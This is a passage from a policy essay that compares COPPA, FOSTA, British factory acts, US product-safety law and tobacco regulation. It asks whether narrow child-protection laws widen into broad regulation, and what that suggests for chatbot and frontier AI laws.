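The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. Congress was following the advice of the Federal Trade Commission, which had asked for a law on children while leaving adults' privacy to the industry's voluntary efforts (FTC, 1999). Internet companies largely accepted the law.

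In May 2000 the FTC changed its position on adults and asked Congress for a privacy law covering all consumer websites. It had found in a survey that only 20% of busy commercial sites followed all four basic principles: telling people what data the site collects, giving them a choice about its use, letting them see it, and keeping it secure. Among the 100 most popular sites the figure was 42%, according to CBS News.

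This looks like MacDonagh's third stage, in which an agency reports a gap and asks for a wider law, except that the FTC can't have learned much from enforcing COPPA's rules, which had taken effect only a month before. Its evidence came from surveys of websites. The FTC approved *Privacy Online* (2000), the report making the request, by three votes to two. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and objected that the majority was abandoning self-regulation without good reason.

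Congress did not pass the law, and in 2001 a new FTC chairman dropped the request and promised to enforce existing law more strictly. The later bill that got furthest passed a House committee 53 to 2 in 2022 but never reached the floor, partly because Californians didn't want it to override their state's stronger law. Congress still hasn't passed a comprehensive privacy law, 28 years after COPPA.

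COPPA may have made that delay easier by taking children, the most sympathetic victims, out of the argument, though nobody has shown that it did. Congress had a simpler reason to hesitate, since advertising based on adults' data pays for much of the internet. COPPA's main tool, parental consent, was also hard to extend to adults.

Children's privacy rules did spread to older children and more jurisdictions. Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, which took full effect in 2021, protects everyone under 18, and California, Maryland, Vermont and Nebraska have since passed similar laws. The highest protected age therefore rose from 12 to 17, but the codes still cover only children. In Britain, the order was the reverse of what the stepping-stone claim would predict. Parliament had passed general data protection laws long before, and the 2018 version required the privacy regulator to write a code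 for children.

### FOSTA

Section 230, part of a 1996 law, protects websites from most liability for what their users post. It blocked lawsuits by families of girls whom traffickers had advertised on the website Backpage. In 2018 Congress made an exception by passing the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA. The act let victims and states pursue websites over sex trafficking and created a crime of running a website to promote prostitution.

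The Internet Association, a trade group that represented Facebook and Google, opposed the Senate version until November 2017, when it switched sides after the sponsors narrowed what a website had to know before it could be liable. Facebook also supported the bill. The New York Times later reported, citing congressional staff and people in the industry, that Facebook hoped its support would repair its relations with both parties. The law would have relatively little effect on Facebook because the company was not in the business of selling sex.

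Prosecutors rarely charged anyone with FOSTA's new offence. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, counted at least 11 federal criminal cases against people who ran such websites from 2014 to 2020, and only one used it. Justice Department officials said this was because the law was still new and older laws worked. The government had seized Backpage, its main target, five days before FOSTA took effect, so it hadn't needed the new law to do so. By March 2021 no victim had received damages or restitution under the new offence, and a court had dismissed the only civil suit that relied on it.

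FOSTA changed how websites behaved. Craigslist closed its personal ads within days of the Senate vote, and GAO found that many sites had moved overseas, where investigators had more trouble getting evidence. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* cites studies suggesting that the law put sex workers in more danger by pushing them onto the street. According to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021), critics saw GAO's findings as confirming their warnings.

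That record made it harder to win support for broader reform. Brookings thought FOSTA, which passed with wide support from both parties, should have been the obvious model for changing Section 230 again, but concluded that it was a discouraging one. The EARN IT Act, which would have made a similar exception for child sexual abuse material, never became law. Whether or not it satisfies voters, a narrow law that works badly can hurt a broad one, because opponents can use it as a warning.

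Court rulings on FOSTA have been mixed. In 2021 the Texas Supreme Court relied partly on it to let trafficking victims sue Facebook under a state law, although the company had supported FOSTA. The next year a federal appeals court ruled in a case against Reddit that victims must show the website itself knowingly took part in trafficking, which few can do. Platform liability has changed more through suits over addictive or unsafe design, like those Meta settled, which rely on a different legal theory.

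### What separated the outcomes

| Case | First narrow law | Agency | Industry position | Years to a broad law | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British factories | 1802 | Four inspectors from 1833 | Mostly hostile, though some large mills stood to gain | 65 (1867) | Inspectors' reports, workers' campaigns, a royal commission |
| US product safety | 1953 for fabrics, 1956 for refrigerators | Several existing ones, then a new commission in 1973 | Preferred voluntary standards | 16 from the refrigerator law (1972) | A national commission's report |
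| Tobacco | 1965 for warnings, 1992 for sales to minors | FDA from 2009 | Hostile until the market leader backed a bill | 44 from the first law, 17 from the second (2009) | Court defeat, lawsuits, a compromise with Philip Morris |
| Online privacy | 1998 | FTC, which already existed | Accepted rules for children, resisted them for adults | None after 28 | None |
| FOSTA | 2018 | No new agency | Opposed, then supported an amended bill | None after 8 | None |

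Factory inspectors and the product-safety commission had to record harm and report it to legislators. FOSTA gave nobody that job, apart from a one-off report by auditors. But the FTC surveyed websites, published the results and formally asked for a broader law, and still did not get one. Having an official who looks for gaps probably helps a law to widen, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

The type of remedy had more effect on whether a law widened. A fence protects anyone who walks past it, and the method behind a toy safety standard can be applied to lawn mowers with little change, but parental consent doesn't work for adults. The chatbot laws contain both types of remedy. Unlike its parental notices and time limits, SB 1119's risk assessments and audits could be adapted to other dangers.

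The broad law's cost to companies also mattered. Fences were a small expense for a profitable mill, even if owners complained about them, while a general privacy law threatened the way websites made their money. Congress passed the tobacco law only after promising that cigarettes would stay on sale. A frontier law that requires published safety plans would, like the fences, cost companies relatively little. One that could stop a company from releasing its best model would meet far more resistance, and a child-safety law would do little to reduce that resistance.

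Child-protection laws are also more likely to widen when the industry is divided. Large mills may have gained from the 1833 Factory Act, and Philip Morris wanted FDA regulation when most of its competitors didn't. No comparable group of internet companies pushed for a general privacy law in 2000. AI companies have already split over frontier rules, which is a better sign for frontier law than anything in the child-safety statutes. But winning such support can require large concessions, as the limits on the FDA's powers suggest.

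Finally, the wording of a narrow law can block a broader one. The 1965 tobacco law expressly barred state rules on advertising. Other tobacco laws blocked broader regulation unintentionally, when the Supreme Court read them together as a complete scheme. Legislators can reduce both risks by leaving out preemption and stating that the law does not limit anyone's power to regulate other AI dangers. This would not hurt them politically if the bill is otherwise popular.

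### How much five cases can prove

These conditions are easy to find after the fact, and none of them fits every case neatly. Even a perfect fit could be luck. Three of the five cases produced a broad law and two didn't. If a coin toss decided whether a condition was present in each case, the condition would match all five outcomes one time in 32. A historian who tried ten such conditions would have a 27% chance of finding at least one perfect match.

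The selection is also biased towards laws that widened. People write books about the 1833 Act because it grew into modern labour law. Fewer remember the British laws on child chimney sweeps. Parliament passed four of them, starting in 1788, before an 1875 law that relied on licences and the police stopped the practice. These laws became stricter but never extended beyond chimney sweeping. Britain's 1955 ban on horror comics for children has led to only a handful of prosecutions and no general law on publishing. A fair sample would include many more laws like these, and the share that widened would almost certainly be lower than three in five.

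The laws that widened also took at least 16 years to do so, and the change from the 1992 tobacco law to the 2009 Act took 17. At that speed, a chatbot law passed in 2025 would lead to a frontier law in the early 2040s. California, New York and Illinois have already passed frontier laws, so the slow process in these histories can't have produced them.

These cases differ from frontier AI mainly because the wider harm was already happening. Mill workers had already lost hands when Parliament required fences. The product-safety commission could point to 30,000 deaths a year and the FDA to more than 400,000. The harm to adults' privacy was harder to see, but websites were already collecting their data. In every case, enforcing or studying the narrow law put officials in contact with people suffering the wider harm. Officials who investigate chatbots and suicidal teenagers will meet many families,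 but they won't meet victims of a virus that an AI model helped to design.
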